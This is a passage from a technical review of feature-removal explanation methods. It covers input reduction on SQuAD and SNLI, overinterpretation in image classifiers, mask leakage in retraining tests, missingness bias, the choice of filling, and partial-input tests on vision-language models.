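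Feng and colleagues mainly blame overconfidence. Ordinary training rewards a model for confident correct answers and never includes questions that have no correct answer, so the model doesn't learn to lower its confidence when a question stops making sense. They checked whether the cause was training for too long, but versions of the SQuAD model from earlier in training gave similar results.

If they are right, "did" is not a spurious feature of SQuAD, because it does not predict any particular answer. The model still had the whole paragraph and could have picked the phrase that people were most likely to ask about. In another of their examples, a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next, after one other word was deleted. Whether a word like "did" survives can therefore depend on the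 order of earlier deletions.

The evidence for a real spurious feature is stronger on SNLI. One premise describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis has two men dancing. When the hypothesis is reduced to "dancing", it follows from the premise, but the model still predicted a contradiction with a confidence of 0.71. Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced hypotheses to a second model with a different architecture, and it made the same prediction as the first for 81.3% of them. Two models are unlikely to share that many quirks by accident. Feng and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a model learned to predict SNLI labels from the hypothesis alone, so single words in this dataset carry information about the label that doesn't depend on the premise.

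### Training a model to be unsure

As a remedy, Feng and colleagues continued training each model on a mixture of full and reduced inputs, with the aim of maximising

sum over full inputs of log(probability of the correct answer) + λ × sum over reduced inputs of the entropy of the output.

Entropy is highest when a model spreads its probability evenly over all the answers, so the second term rewards uncertain predictions on fragments. The weight of that reward, λ, was small (0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI). They then ran input reduction again on the new models.

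| Data | Words left before | Words left after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 4.97 | 77.41 | 78.03 |
| SNLI | 1.50 | 2.20 | 85.71 | 85.72 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 2.87 | 61.61 | 61.54 |

The question about Astor's money now shrank to "spend Astor money on?" instead of "did", and the hypothesis that had shrunk to "dancing" now shrank to "two man dancing", which does contradict the premise. People's F1 score on reduced SQuAD questions rose from 31.72 to 51.61. Their accuracy also rose on VQA and on two of the three SNLI labels, but fell from 52.66% to 50.50% on the third. Training on randomly shortened inputs of the same length did not produce this improvement, so the improvement depends on which fragments are used.

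The new models were trained on exactly the kind of input that the test produces. They learned to be less confident about fragments, but this doesn't show that they process complete questions any differently. Their accuracy barely changed, as one would expect if they still process complete questions the same way.

### Confident predictions from 5% of the pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the same behaviour in image classifiers. They define overinterpretation as a confident prediction from features in which people see no evidence for the class. Their main dataset was CIFAR-10, which has 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, ships and birds. They ranked the pixels of every image with the 2019 backward selection algorithm for sufficient input subsets, kept the top 5% (about 51 pixels)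 and set the rest to the average colour. The table gives results for ResNet20, a small convolutional network.

| Network trained on | Tested on | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| full images | full images | 92.52 |
| full images | 5% of pixels, selected | 92.48 |
| full images | 5% of pixels, random | 9.98 |
| 5% of pixels, selected | 5% of pixels, selected | 92.49 |
| 5% of pixels, random | 5% of pixels, random | 50.25 |

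Four people classified 100 of the selected subsets and were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. They were right 40.0% of the time when shown 30% of the pixels, and 68.2% when shown half. They had no practice images, but the network in the second row had never seen sparse images either.

The first two rows match because backward selection keeps the pixels that best preserve the network's own prediction, right or wrong. When it succeeds on nearly every image, accuracy has to stay nearly the same. The second row therefore confirms that such small subsets exist, and the third shows that they are unusual, since the network does no better than guessing on a random 5% of pixels. A 32 × 32 image has more than 10⁸⁶ subsets of 51 pixels, so the search has a vast number of candidates. The network's confidence in a mostly blank image may also be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary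 photographs.

Often even fewer pixels were enough. With ResNet20, the average sufficient input subset for 99% confidence covered 2.4% of the image, or about 24 pixels. The network's confidence was also 0.035 higher on average for the 5% subsets than for the full images.

### Border pixels and bamboo

Backward selection is too slow for ImageNet, where each image had 89,401 pixels, so Carter and colleagues developed a faster version. Batched Gradient SIS works as follows:

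1. Compute the gradient of the network's confidence with respect to the mask. One pass backwards through the network estimates, for every remaining pixel, how removing it would change the confidence.
2. Remove the 100 pixels whose loss should do the least harm, and record them as a batch.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until the image is blank, which takes about 900 rounds.
4. Restore the batches in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold.

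Finding one subset for each of 32 images took one to two minutes. Running the network on the final subset confirms that it is sufficient with this filling. The subset may not be minimal, because the last batch can include pixels that weren't needed, and because a gradient predicts the effect of slightly changing the mask better than the effect of completely removing 100 pixels.

With Inception v3 and a threshold of 90%, the average subset covered 9.1% of the image. In a photograph of a pizza, the subset followed the edge of the plate and the table behind it. In photographs of a traffic light and a street sign, the subsets consisted of sky. In a photograph of a giant panda, the subset included bamboo, which probably appears in many of the dataset's panda photographs. Bamboo would be a spurious feature in the full sense, since it helps to predict the label but isn't part of the panda.

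Across 1,000 images, the selected pixels clustered along the borders, although the main object is usually near the centre. Carter and colleagues concluded that the network relies heavily on backgrounds, but their own checks on CIFAR-10 suggest more caution. The ResNet20 subsets for that dataset clustered along the bottom border, which the researchers traced to how the algorithm broke ties between equally unimportant pixels. With random tie-breaking, the pixels moved towards the centre. Batched Gradient SIS, run on the same dataset, produced subsets at the edges. They point out that every subset is sufficient whichever algorithm found it. But if the location changes with the algorithm, it doesn't show which part of a photograph the network normally uses.

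The border result shows that background pixels can be enough by themselves, but not that the prediction depends on them. Batched Gradient SIS often removed the most noticeable pixels of the object first, which would also happen if the panda and the bamboo were each sufficient. Testing whether the network needs the bamboo would require showing it the same panda against a different background.

### Do the same pixels convince another network?

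If a subset contains a pattern that is common throughout the dataset, other networks trained on that dataset should often recognise it. Carter and colleagues took the 5% subsets that one ResNet18 classified with 94.8% accuracy and gave them to three other networks. A second ResNet18, differing only in its random starting values, scored 25.8%. ResNet20 scored 29.2%, and VGG16, another convolutional network, scored 27.5%.

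This is better than guessing but far below the 81.3% agreement on reduced SNLI hypotheses. Carter and colleagues infer that the images contain many different patterns and that each network happens to learn a few of them. Another possible explanation is that most of the subset's effect comes from peculiarities of the network used to select it.

Their two partial remedies build on the first interpretation. One is an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks. An ensemble of five ResNet18 networks was 96.1% accurate, compared with an average of 95.2% for a single network, and its sufficient subsets were larger. The other is input dropout, which randomly blanks 20% of the pixels in both training and testing. This also made the subsets larger. It lowered ResNet20's accuracy on ordinary images from 92.5% to 91.0%, but raised it from 69.4% to 75.5% on images with added noise, blur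 and other damage.

Carter and colleagues treat a larger subset as a sign of less overinterpretation, because people classify larger subsets more accurately. This is doubtful for ensembles, because a subset has to produce high confidence in several networks at once, so it will be larger even if each network still responds to its own meaningless scatter of pixels. Subset size also depends on how a network's confidence is calibrated. When the researchers corrected VGG16's inflated confidence, its average subset grew from 2.2% to 8.3% of the image, but the number of test images that reached the 99% confidence threshold fell from 9,048 to 23. The improvement on damaged images is better evidence for input dropout, because it doesn't depend on subset size.

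They also found that correctly classified images had larger subsets than misclassified ones, and suggest that predictions from very small subsets may generalise badly. In 2025, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake found the opposite on ImageNet, where wrong predictions had larger sets. The two studies used different images, fillings and stopping rules. For now, the size of a sufficient set doesn't seem to be a reliable warning sign.

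### New networks trained on the kept pixels

Carter and colleagues tested whether the original networks were simply overconfident about strange inputs. They trained new networks on only the selected 5% of pixels in each training image and tested them on the selected 5% in each test image. The new ResNet20 networks reached 92.49% accuracy, almost the same as with full images. The researchers took this as proof that the selected pixels contain real statistical signals that hold across the dataset but that people can't see.

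The objection is that a trained network chose the pixels in both the training and test images, and its choice depends on the class it predicted. A new network could therefore learn to recover the first network's prediction from which pixels were selected, without finding any pattern that exists in the photographs independently of the selection.

Carter and colleagues' supplementary results strongly support this objection. They trained each type of network on subsets chosen by each of the others, and took the similar accuracies as a sign that the signals aren't specific to any one model. The table combines these results with the accuracies on full images.

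| Training and test images | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | 92.52 | 95.17 | 93.69 |
| 5% chosen by ResNet20 | 92.49 | 92.53 | 92.47 |
| 5% chosen by ResNet18 | 94.88 | 94.96 | 94.88 |
| 5% chosen by VGG16 | 92.05 | 92.57 | 92.60 |

Within each of the last three rows, the accuracies are nearly the same, so accuracy depends much more on which network chose the pixels than on which one learns from them. ResNet20 does better with only the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 chose (94.88%) than with the complete images (92.52%). Removing 95% of an image can't add evidence about what it shows, so the gain must come from the selection. ResNet18 had already done part of the classification when it chose the pixels, and the new network could use the result.

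The first network's answer could reach the new one through the colours of the kept pixels, their positions or both. Positions alone could be enough, because ten classes need only ten distinguishable patterns. When Carter and colleagues trained ResNet20 on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the subsets, accuracy fell only from 92.49% to 92.26%, which counts against an exact positional code. A looser pattern, such as a cluster near the top of the image, could still survive cropping and mirroring. Giving every kept pixel the same colour and training a network on the positions alone would test this directly, but they report no such experiment.

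### How a mask gives away the class

Later work showed that a mask can itself reveal the class. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studied methods that train two networks together: a selector that picks features, and a predictor that classifies the input from those features alone. With L2X, one such method, the selector kept a single pixel of each handwritten digit, and the predictor classified the digits with 96.0% accuracy. No single pixel contains that much information about a digit, so the selector must have classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the position of the pixel it kept.

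Jethani and colleagues proved that this is the best strategy for such a pair under common conditions: the input determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and the method penalises every extra feature. The selector can then assign one position to each class and never needs to keep more than one feature.

They also proved that these methods can leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. In one of their examples, a patient has chest pain. If the patient's troponin level is abnormal, a sign of heart injury, cardiac imaging is the best evidence for predicting death, but if the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. The selector can use the troponin level to choose which scan to pass to the predictor, then leave troponin out of the explanation. A spurious feature could be left out in the same way. If a network used a hospital's tag to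 choose which part of an X-ray to examine, the explanation might contain only the bones.

Backward selection doesn't train two networks together, so they can't develop a shared code. Any leakage in Carter and colleagues' experiment would be a side effect of choosing pixels that favour one class. But Jethani and colleagues warn that a network retrained on masked inputs can learn whatever code the masks contain, and that warning applies to any selection method.

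Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, worked out when this happens. They studied tests that remove the pixels an attribution method ranks highest, retrain a classifier and measure how far its accuracy falls. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after filling. I(A; B) is the mutual information of A and B, the number of bits that one reveals about the other. A vertical bar means "when one already knows". Then

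I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side limits how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is supposed to measure. The second term is the information in the mask. The third term is the information the mask would add beyond the filled image. It offsets the second term only if the filling hides the mask.

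They illustrate this with a task in which the class is the side of the image, left or right, where an object appears. If both sides are equally likely, the class carries one bit of information. Suppose an explanation method marks the object correctly and the test covers it with black. The remaining pixels contain no information about the side, so the first term is 0. The position of the black patch reveals the side, so the second term is 1. The patch is visible in the filled image, so the third term is 0. The total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy even though every relevant pixel has been removed. If the filling hid the patch completely, the third term would be 1 and the total would be 0.

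Their remedy fills each gap from the neighbouring pixels and adds noise, so that the mask is hard to detect. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) instead avoids the problem by choosing training masks without reference to the image or its class, so the masks can't contain information about the class. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) includes Rong and colleagues' test to guard against this leakage.

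Carter and colleagues kept the important pixels instead of removing them, but Rong and colleagues note that a similar analysis covers that case. A single fixed colour also makes the mask easy to detect, because few real pixels have exactly that colour. The retraining control therefore did not prevent the new networks from using the mask.

### What survives the objection?

This objection doesn't apply to the random subsets, because their positions have nothing to do with the class. Networks trained and tested on a random 5% of each CIFAR-10 image's pixels still reached 50.25% to 53.66% accuracy, about five times the rate for guessing, so a few scattered pixels do carry information about the class. With ResNet20, selected subsets scored 42 points higher than random ones. That gap could come from better pixels, leakage or both, and the control doesn't show how much each contributes.

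On ImageNet, leakage can account for less of the result. Inception v3 was 77.2% accurate on full images, 71.4% when trained and tested on a selected 10% of the pixels, and 64.5% on a random 10%. Selection therefore added only about 7 points (and 10 for another network, ResNet50). When an answer counted as correct if the true class was among the network's top five, Inception v3 did slightly worse with the selected pixels (83.7%) than with random ones (85.4%). This also suggests that the selected pixels mainly convey the first network's answer, and that they contained little evidence for the true class when that answer was wrong.

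However, real information isn't necessarily spurious. A random 10% of an ImageNet photograph is about 8,900 pixels, roughly as many as in a 94-by-94-pixel thumbnail. A network that learns to classify such images may be using the object's shape and colour, as a person would with a thumbnail. The people in Carter and colleagues' study saw only selected pixels from CIFAR-10 images, so their poor results don't show that people would fail on these ImageNet images.

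Networks trained on full photographs make confident predictions from a few pixels in which people see almost nothing, and this finding doesn't depend on the control. But the control doesn't establish that the dataset is the cause. The poor transfer between networks suggests that the networks themselves are at least partly responsible. The reduced SNLI hypotheses are better evidence of a spurious feature in the data, because they worked on a second architecture without retraining.

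### Later models

Carter and colleagues also applied Batched Gradient SIS to a vision transformer and found similarly meaningless subsets, but they support this only with examples. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake provide broader evidence in their 2025 comparison, where they found small sufficient sets in newer convolutional networks and transformers. They didn't test whether people could recognise the class from those sets, so they reproduced only half of the overinterpretation result.

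Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extended the work to text in *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?*, which tested CodeBERT, BERT, XLNet and an early GPT model. In one task, a model finds program code that matches a description. The sufficient subset of "Read a text file line by line" was the letters "red" and "lin", and the model still found the right code. They also masked 15%, 40% or 80% of the text. With 80% masked, CodeBERT's score on Python code fell from 0.86 to 0.82. They conclude that overinterpretation is common in pretrained language models.

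Their evidence does not fully support this conclusion. They count a loss of up to 10 percentage points as similar performance, even where the original score was low. DeepCS, an older code search model, returned the right code as its first result 51% of the time without masking and 42% with 80% masking, a loss of almost a fifth. They also trained new models on the sufficient subsets, so the selection may have leaked the answer here too. For BERT, the masking rate is the share of words hidden during pretraining, when the model learns to predict them. A model that learns well from text with 80% of the words missing may still need most of the words in a sentence to make a prediction.

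## Does removing features distort what the model does?

Removing a feature usually means replacing it with something else, so the output depends on the replacement as well as the model. The replacement may therefore cause a change in the prediction or help keep it the same.

### One applicant, many fillings

The toy lender approves anyone in postcode P, and anyone with both a high income and no past default. Suppose its last 100 applicants were these:

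| Applicants | Income | Record | Address | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | high | clean | outside P | approved |
| 1 | high | past default | outside P | refused |
| 21 | low | clean | outside P | refused |
| 29 | low | past default | outside P | refused |
| 10 | low | past default | in P | approved |

A new applicant with a high income, a clean record and an address outside P gets his loan. To test whether his income is sufficient, we keep it and remove the other two features. Covert and colleagues describe most ways of doing this as a subset function F(x_S), which computes an output from the kept values x_S alone, so two inputs that agree on the kept features must get the same output. In the formulas below, f is the original model and z stands for the values that replace the removed ones. An output of 1 means approval and 0 means refusal.

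| Removal | F(x_S) | Output when only his income is kept |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | f(x_S, 0) | 0 |
| Default values r | f(x_S, r) | 1 |
| Uniform values | average of f(x_S, z), all z equally likely | 0.75 |
| Features drawn separately | average of f(x_S, z), each zᵢ from its own distribution p(zᵢ) | 0.64 |
| Features drawn together from one data row | average of f(x_S, z), z from p(z) | 0.70 |
| Features drawn to fit the kept ones | average of f(x_S, z), z from p(z given x_S) | 0.975 |
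| Generative model | f(x_S, z) for one z generated to fit x_S | 0 or 1, usually 1 |
| Tree distribution | average over a tree's branches, weighted by the share of the data that follows each | 0.978 |
| Surrogate model | a second model trained to match the average of f given x_S | about 0.975 |
| Zeros in training too | f(x_S, 0), which approximates p(label given x_S) | about 0.975 |
| Separate models | f_S(x_S), from a model trained on S alone | about 0.975 |

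A zero means that a feature is absent, so the first filling gives him a past default and the lender refuses him. The second filling restores his clean record because it uses the most common values as defaults (a low income, a clean record and an address outside P). A whole data row leads to approval if it has a clean record (60 applicants) or an address in P (10). Drawing the two features separately sometimes produces both at once, which leaves fewer approvals: 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64. Among the 40 applicants with a high income, 39 have a clean record, which gives 0.975. The tree figure is for a decision tree that checks the postcode first, then the income, then the record.

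Two common methods of removing features aren't subset functions, because the removed values still affect the output. For tables, LIME replaces a removed value with a different one, which for a yes-or-no feature is always the opposite. Our applicant therefore gets a past default and an address in P, and the lender approves him. An applicant with the same high income who has a clean record and lives in P gets a past default and an address outside P, and the lender refuses her. Blurring an image has a similar weakness, since large shapes such as mountains remain visible.

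Some models can also process an input with a piece left out entirely, but this isn't necessarily neutral either. If the lender's software only checks whether the entries "no past default" and "postcode P" appear on the form, leaving them out has the same effect as filling in zeros.

The choice of filling also changes which set is sufficient. In *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (2020), Covert and colleagues write one form of the search as

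minimise |S| subject to F(x_S) ≥ t.

With t = 0.95, filling the removed features with zeros or with data rows gives {income, no default} for our applicant. Filling them with the most common values, or with values that fit his income, gives {income}. Someone who sees only the shorter set will not learn that a past default would have led to a rejection.

### Black squares and crossword puzzles

The lender applies its formula to every combination of values, including those that never occur, but a trained network has learned only from ordinary inputs. Its output for a half-blank photograph may depend little on what the remaining half shows. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call this distortion missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*.

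They divided 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 16 × 16 pixel squares and removed more and more of them. They painted the removed squares black for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and left them out for ViT-S, a small vision transformer. Leaving squares out works because a transformer converts each square into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the square's position, and can process any number of tokens.

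ResNet-50 misclassified one photograph of a flatworm whether the black squares covered prominent, unimportant or random regions. Its answers included "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". ViT-S answered "flatworm" or "sea slug". Across all the photographs, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few classes such as mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons. When a quarter of the image was black, its predictions were largely unrelated to the original class. Results were similar with other fill colours, irregular regions and other convolutional networks.

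The vision transformer's advantage comes only partly from leaving squares out. When Jain and colleagues painted the squares black for both models, ViT-S still had much less bias than ResNet-50, although it did better when the squares were left out.

The bias also made explanations unreliable. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours and compared the highest-ranked squares for every pair of colours. The squares agreed hardly more than random choices would. Removing the top squares changed ResNet-50's predictions about as quickly as removing random ones, so this test couldn't distinguish a good explanation from a useless one. For ViT-S, the model's own LIME explanation clearly did best on this test.

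Missingness bias can make a sufficient set look insufficient. A region may contain all the evidence that a network needs, yet fail the test because the black squares around it resemble a crossword and change the prediction. The search then has to add more of the image.

### Training on inputs with removed parts

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways of removing words from text:

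- hiding the words from the rest of the network through its attention mask, which controls which tokens it can use
- replacing them with the mask token from the model's pretraining
- deleting them, which shortens the text
- setting their internal vectors to zero
- averaging the prediction over replacement words suggested by a language model.

They trained BERT and RoBERTa, two transformer language models, on SNLI and on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words and measured accuracy. The first two methods reduced accuracy the least. With BERT on SST-2, accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero vectors than with mask tokens, and averaging was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

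Hase and colleagues treat lower accuracy as a sign that the inputs are further from the training data. This is doubtful for averaging, because a plausible replacement can be evidence for another label, as when "dreadful" fills the gap in a favourable review. Accuracy then falls even though the sentence looks ordinary.

Hase and colleagues object to explaining predictions with out-of-distribution inputs because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify the sentiment of single words, then explains a prediction by replacing the word with a mask token. The training data never contained that token, so the model's output for it, and therefore the explanation, depends largely on random starting values and design choices. The usual objection is different: one can't tell whether the missing information or the strange input changed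 the output. Hase and colleagues don't find this convincing for a particular trained model, since replacing the features did change its prediction.

Their remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds a second copy of every training input, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random. Accuracy on complete inputs fell by an average of only 0.7 points across six datasets, while accuracy on inputs with removed words rose by up to 22.9 points. After this training, the choice of filling made almost no difference. Jain and colleagues had similar success with ResNet-50 when they removed half of the squares at random during training, whereas ViT-S hardly changed. They also point out that an explanation of the retrained network might not hold for the original one.

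### Correcting the output instead

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct the model's outputs without changing the model itself. One of their examples is a vision transformer that detected a tumour in a brain scan, but classified the scan as healthy when black squares covered irrelevant regions, even though the tumour was still visible.

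They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class c on complete inputs (p_c) and on inputs with removed parts (q_c):

bias = sum over all classes of q_c × ln(q_c / p_c).

If the model predicts "tumour" for half of the complete scans but only a fifth of the masked ones, the bias is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.19. This measure can miss errors that cancel out. If masking changed as many predictions from "healthy" to "tumour" as from "tumour" to "healthy", the bias would be zero.

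Their method, MCal, replaces the model's vector of class scores, z, with Wz + b. It fits W and b so that the corrected output on a masked input matches the model's prediction on the complete one. For a model with two classes, W and b contain only six numbers in total. The researchers recommend fitting a separate correction for each share of removed features. They tested MCal on medical images, exam questions and patient records, using a vision transformer, Llama-3.1-8B and XGBoost (a boosted-tree model). It often reduced the bias more than retraining or changing the architecture did. XGBoost can handle missing values without filling them in, but on two datasets this made the bias worse.

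Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often superficial. They also report that LIME and SHAP found features that preserved the prediction better after the correction. Part of that improvement comes from MCal's training, which rewards restoring the original prediction even when the removed part contained the tumour and a faithful test should show the prediction changing. The correction also needs the model's scores, which companies that sell access to language models don't always provide.

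Researchers can tell a language model that follows instructions that words have been removed. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces words with a visible "redacted" marker instead of deleting them, to preserve the grammar. The prompts in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) also tell the model that words may be missing and let it answer "unknown". That option gives the model an alternative to guessing, but the model may not use it when the evidence is gone.

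Generative models can now remove an object from a photograph and paint a plausible background in its place, but they still make mistakes. In an audit for *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), the correct object had been removed in 93.3% of judgments, and the task still made sense in 86.1%.

### Overconfidence or evidence?

There are two possible explanations for a nonsensical sufficient set, such as the question "did" or a scatter of pixels. The model may just be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs, in which case we learn little from the set about the original prediction, which may have depended on quite different features. Or the model may have learned to treat the fragment as full evidence for the class. That would be a fault even if nobody ever gives the model a blanked-out image, because the fragment could also decide the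 answer for ordinary inputs.

The two readings lead to different expectations:

| Test | If the model is only overconfident | If it treats the fragment as full evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use a different filling | the prediction often changes | the prediction usually stays |
| Train on inputs with random parts removed | confidence in the fragment falls | confidence stays high if the data support the fragment |
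| Try another network trained on the same data | the networks often disagree | they usually agree if the data support the fragment |
| Put the fragment into ordinary inputs of another class | little happens | the prediction often switches |

The last test is the most direct, because it uses the original model and nearly ordinary inputs. Adebayo and colleagues used it when they added a hospital tag to other X-rays. It is harder to apply to a scatter of pixels, because the scatter would look strange in any photograph.

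Hase and colleagues' experiments provide evidence from the second test. For each input, they tried random selections of words, limited to about 1,000 runs of the model, and kept the best. The sufficiency gap below is the confidence lost when the model is given only the selected words. The removal loss is the confidence lost when words chosen to make that loss large are removed. Both are in percentage points, averaged over selections of 5% to 50% of the words.

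| Data | Sufficiency gap, ordinary training | Sufficiency gap, Counterfactual Training | Removal loss, ordinary training | Removal loss, Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |
| BoolQ | −0.58 | −2.51 | 55.78 | 31.62 |
| Evidence Inference | −17.05 | −12.69 | 42.81 | 26.48 |
| FEVER | −1.51 | −1.24 | 32.47 | 18.84 |
| MultiRC | −7.42 | −5.97 | 35.29 | 22.19 |

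On SNLI, the ordinary models were slightly more confident with the selected words than with the whole input. After Counterfactual Training, the best selections lost 15 points of confidence, which suggests much of the selections' apparent sufficiency came from overconfidence. On the other four datasets the sufficiency gap changed little, as one would expect if the selected words do predict the label. But those datasets pair a long document with a question or claim that the researchers never removed, so the models' input was never just a fragment.

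The removal losses shrank on every dataset, by up to 24 points. With ordinary training, part of the loss that seemed to show how much the removed words mattered must therefore have come from how the models handled incomplete text.

For SNLI, both readings are probably partly right. The retraining result supports overconfidence, but the high agreement between Feng and colleagues' two models suggests that the data contain a real pattern. For Carter and colleagues' pixels, the poor transfer between networks is stronger evidence of overconfidence.

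### When the filling restores what was removed

Realistic filling produces fewer strange inputs but creates the opposite bias. If the kept features predict the removed ones, the filling can put the removed information back. The lender's applicant gets 0.975 when his record is filled in to fit his income, because nearly everyone with a high income has a clean record. His record therefore looks unimportant, although changing it would get him refused. The same happened in the smile experiment, where the generative model drew another smile.

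Realistic filling can also make a feature look sufficient when the model never uses it. Suppose the application form has a question about home ownership, the lender ignores the answer, and every past applicant who owned a home also had a high income and a clean record. If we keep only "owns a home" and fill in the rest realistically, the lender approves every time, so "owns a home" counts as a sufficient set.

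Covert and colleagues nevertheless argue for replacing removed features with values that fit the kept ones, because only this approach is consistent with the standard rules of probability. The result then measures how much information the kept features carry about the model's output. Home ownership carries such information, but the result would mislead an applicant who wants to know which facts the lender used.

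Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, give another argument for realistic filling. A second lender could differ from the first only in refusing people in P who have a high income. None of the 100 past applicants belongs to that group, so both lenders would have made the same decisions. Yet when the removed features are filled in from data rows, keeping only a high income gives 0.70 for the first lender and 0.60 for the second. The difference comes entirely from combinations that never occur in the data. With values that fit the income, both lenders get 0.975.

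Lin and colleagues prove in general that two models agreeing on all realistic inputs always agree when the filling is drawn to fit the kept features, but can disagree when it comes from fixed values or data rows. A developer can exploit this difference in an audit. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers modified models so that LIME and SHAP no longer revealed the models' reliance on sensitive features, and other work showing that realistic filling can expose that reliance.

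The same paper also proves a disadvantage of realistic filling. Let L be the model's maximum rate of change. With fixed values or data rows, the output after removal changes at a rate of at most L as the kept values change. With realistic filling, the replacement values change too, and the limit rises to L + 2BM, where B is the largest absolute value of the model's output and M measures how quickly the distribution of the removed features changes with the kept ones. M is zero for independent features but can be large for closely related ones, so two very similar inputs may get quite different results.

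No way of filling in removed features avoids both biases when the features are closely related. If every applicant with a high income had a clean record, no realistic copy would have both a high income and a past default. Testing whether the record matters would therefore require an unrealistic copy, and a network trained on those applicants would have had no such examples to learn from.

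## What do removal tests show about today's language and vision-language models?

A classifier picks from a fixed list of classes, so it is easy to see whether its prediction has changed. Language and vision-language models write text, so a researcher first has to decide which outputs count as the same. The strictest standard is an identical string of characters. A looser one is the same choice, such as "yes" or option B, whatever the surrounding words. A third is the same meaning, which a person or a second model has to judge by comparing the two texts. The last two standards can give different results, for example when a model picks option B twice but gives incompatible reasons.

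Outputs can also vary when the input stays the same, because language models usually draw each word at random from a range of likely ones. Suppose a model recommends approval for a loan applicant 80% of the time. Two runs on her complete application then agree with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If a researcher deletes an irrelevant sentence and compares one run before with one run after, the answers have a 32% chance of differing, which would wrongly make the sentence look important. For a fair comparison, the researcher needs to run both versions many times and compare how often each answer occurs. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to 0 makes the model choose the most likely word each time, although some variation often remains.

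### Does the answer survive, or only the score?

A partial-input test removes a whole part of the input, such as the question or the image, and checks whether the answer or the score changes. Most published results are average scores, which can hide changes in individual answers. If the number of correct answers to 100 yes-or-no questions falls from 95 to 92, at least 3 answers changed, but as many as 13 may have (8 from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right).

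A model can also keep its score after the image is removed because the answers are predictable. Suppose a benchmark shows three-dimensional objects and asks how many layers each one has, and the answer is 3 for 40% of them. A model that always answers 3 will score 40% without seeing any object. If the test is multiple-choice and the correct number is always the third of five options, a model can score 100% by always choosing the third. An options-only test checks for such clues by removing the question as well, leaving only the possible answers. If a model still scores above chance, the options themselves contain clues to the correct answer.

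In the best-known partial-input tests on text, from 2018, researchers trained models on the sentence pairs of SNLI with the premise removed. The models still predicted the correct label far more often than chance, because the wording of the hypotheses contained clues. This result describes the dataset, since a model trained on both sentences may not use those clues. Recent tests more often train a model on full inputs and remove part of the input only at test time. They measure that model's behaviour directly, but on inputs that the removal has made unfamiliar to it.

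### Removing the picture

Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, tested seven open vision-language models on several benchmarks, including POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a particular object is in a photograph. These models convert a photograph into image tokens, then process the tokens together with the question. When the researchers deleted a random 75% of the image tokens, the accuracy of two small models, Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, fell by only about 3%. Two larger models did slightly better with a quarter of the tokens missing than with all of them.

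This doesn't mean that three quarters of a photograph is unnecessary. Lan and colleagues point out that each token may already contain information from other parts of the picture by the time they delete it, so they also altered the photographs themselves, covering part of each one with black or removing it completely. For questions about objects that were present, they also blacked out the object along its outline or used an image generator to replace it with something unrelated. The table gives percentages for POPE. The last two columns show how often the models still answered "yes".

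| Model | Accuracy, full image | Accuracy, 75% black | Accuracy, no image | "Yes", object blacked out | "Yes", object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 81 | 50 | 90 | 35 |
| InternVL3-8B | 98 | 80 | 50 | 80 | 37 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97 | 78 | 50 | 94 | 34 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94 | 80 | 57 | 83 | 50 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 95 | 77 | 50 | 75 | 27 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94 | 76 | 50 | 87 | 63 |
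| Molmo-7B | 95 | 77 | 51 | 67 | not tested |

Without the image, nearly all the models did no better than guessing, so they can't answer POPE from the question alone. Lan and colleagues conclude that accuracy is insensitive to severe damage to the image, but the figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because guessing already gives 50%. When Qwen3-VL-32B falls from 96% to 81%, it loses a third of its advantage over guessing. Heavy noise reduced accuracy more than black did, and lowered Gemma-3-12B to 54%.

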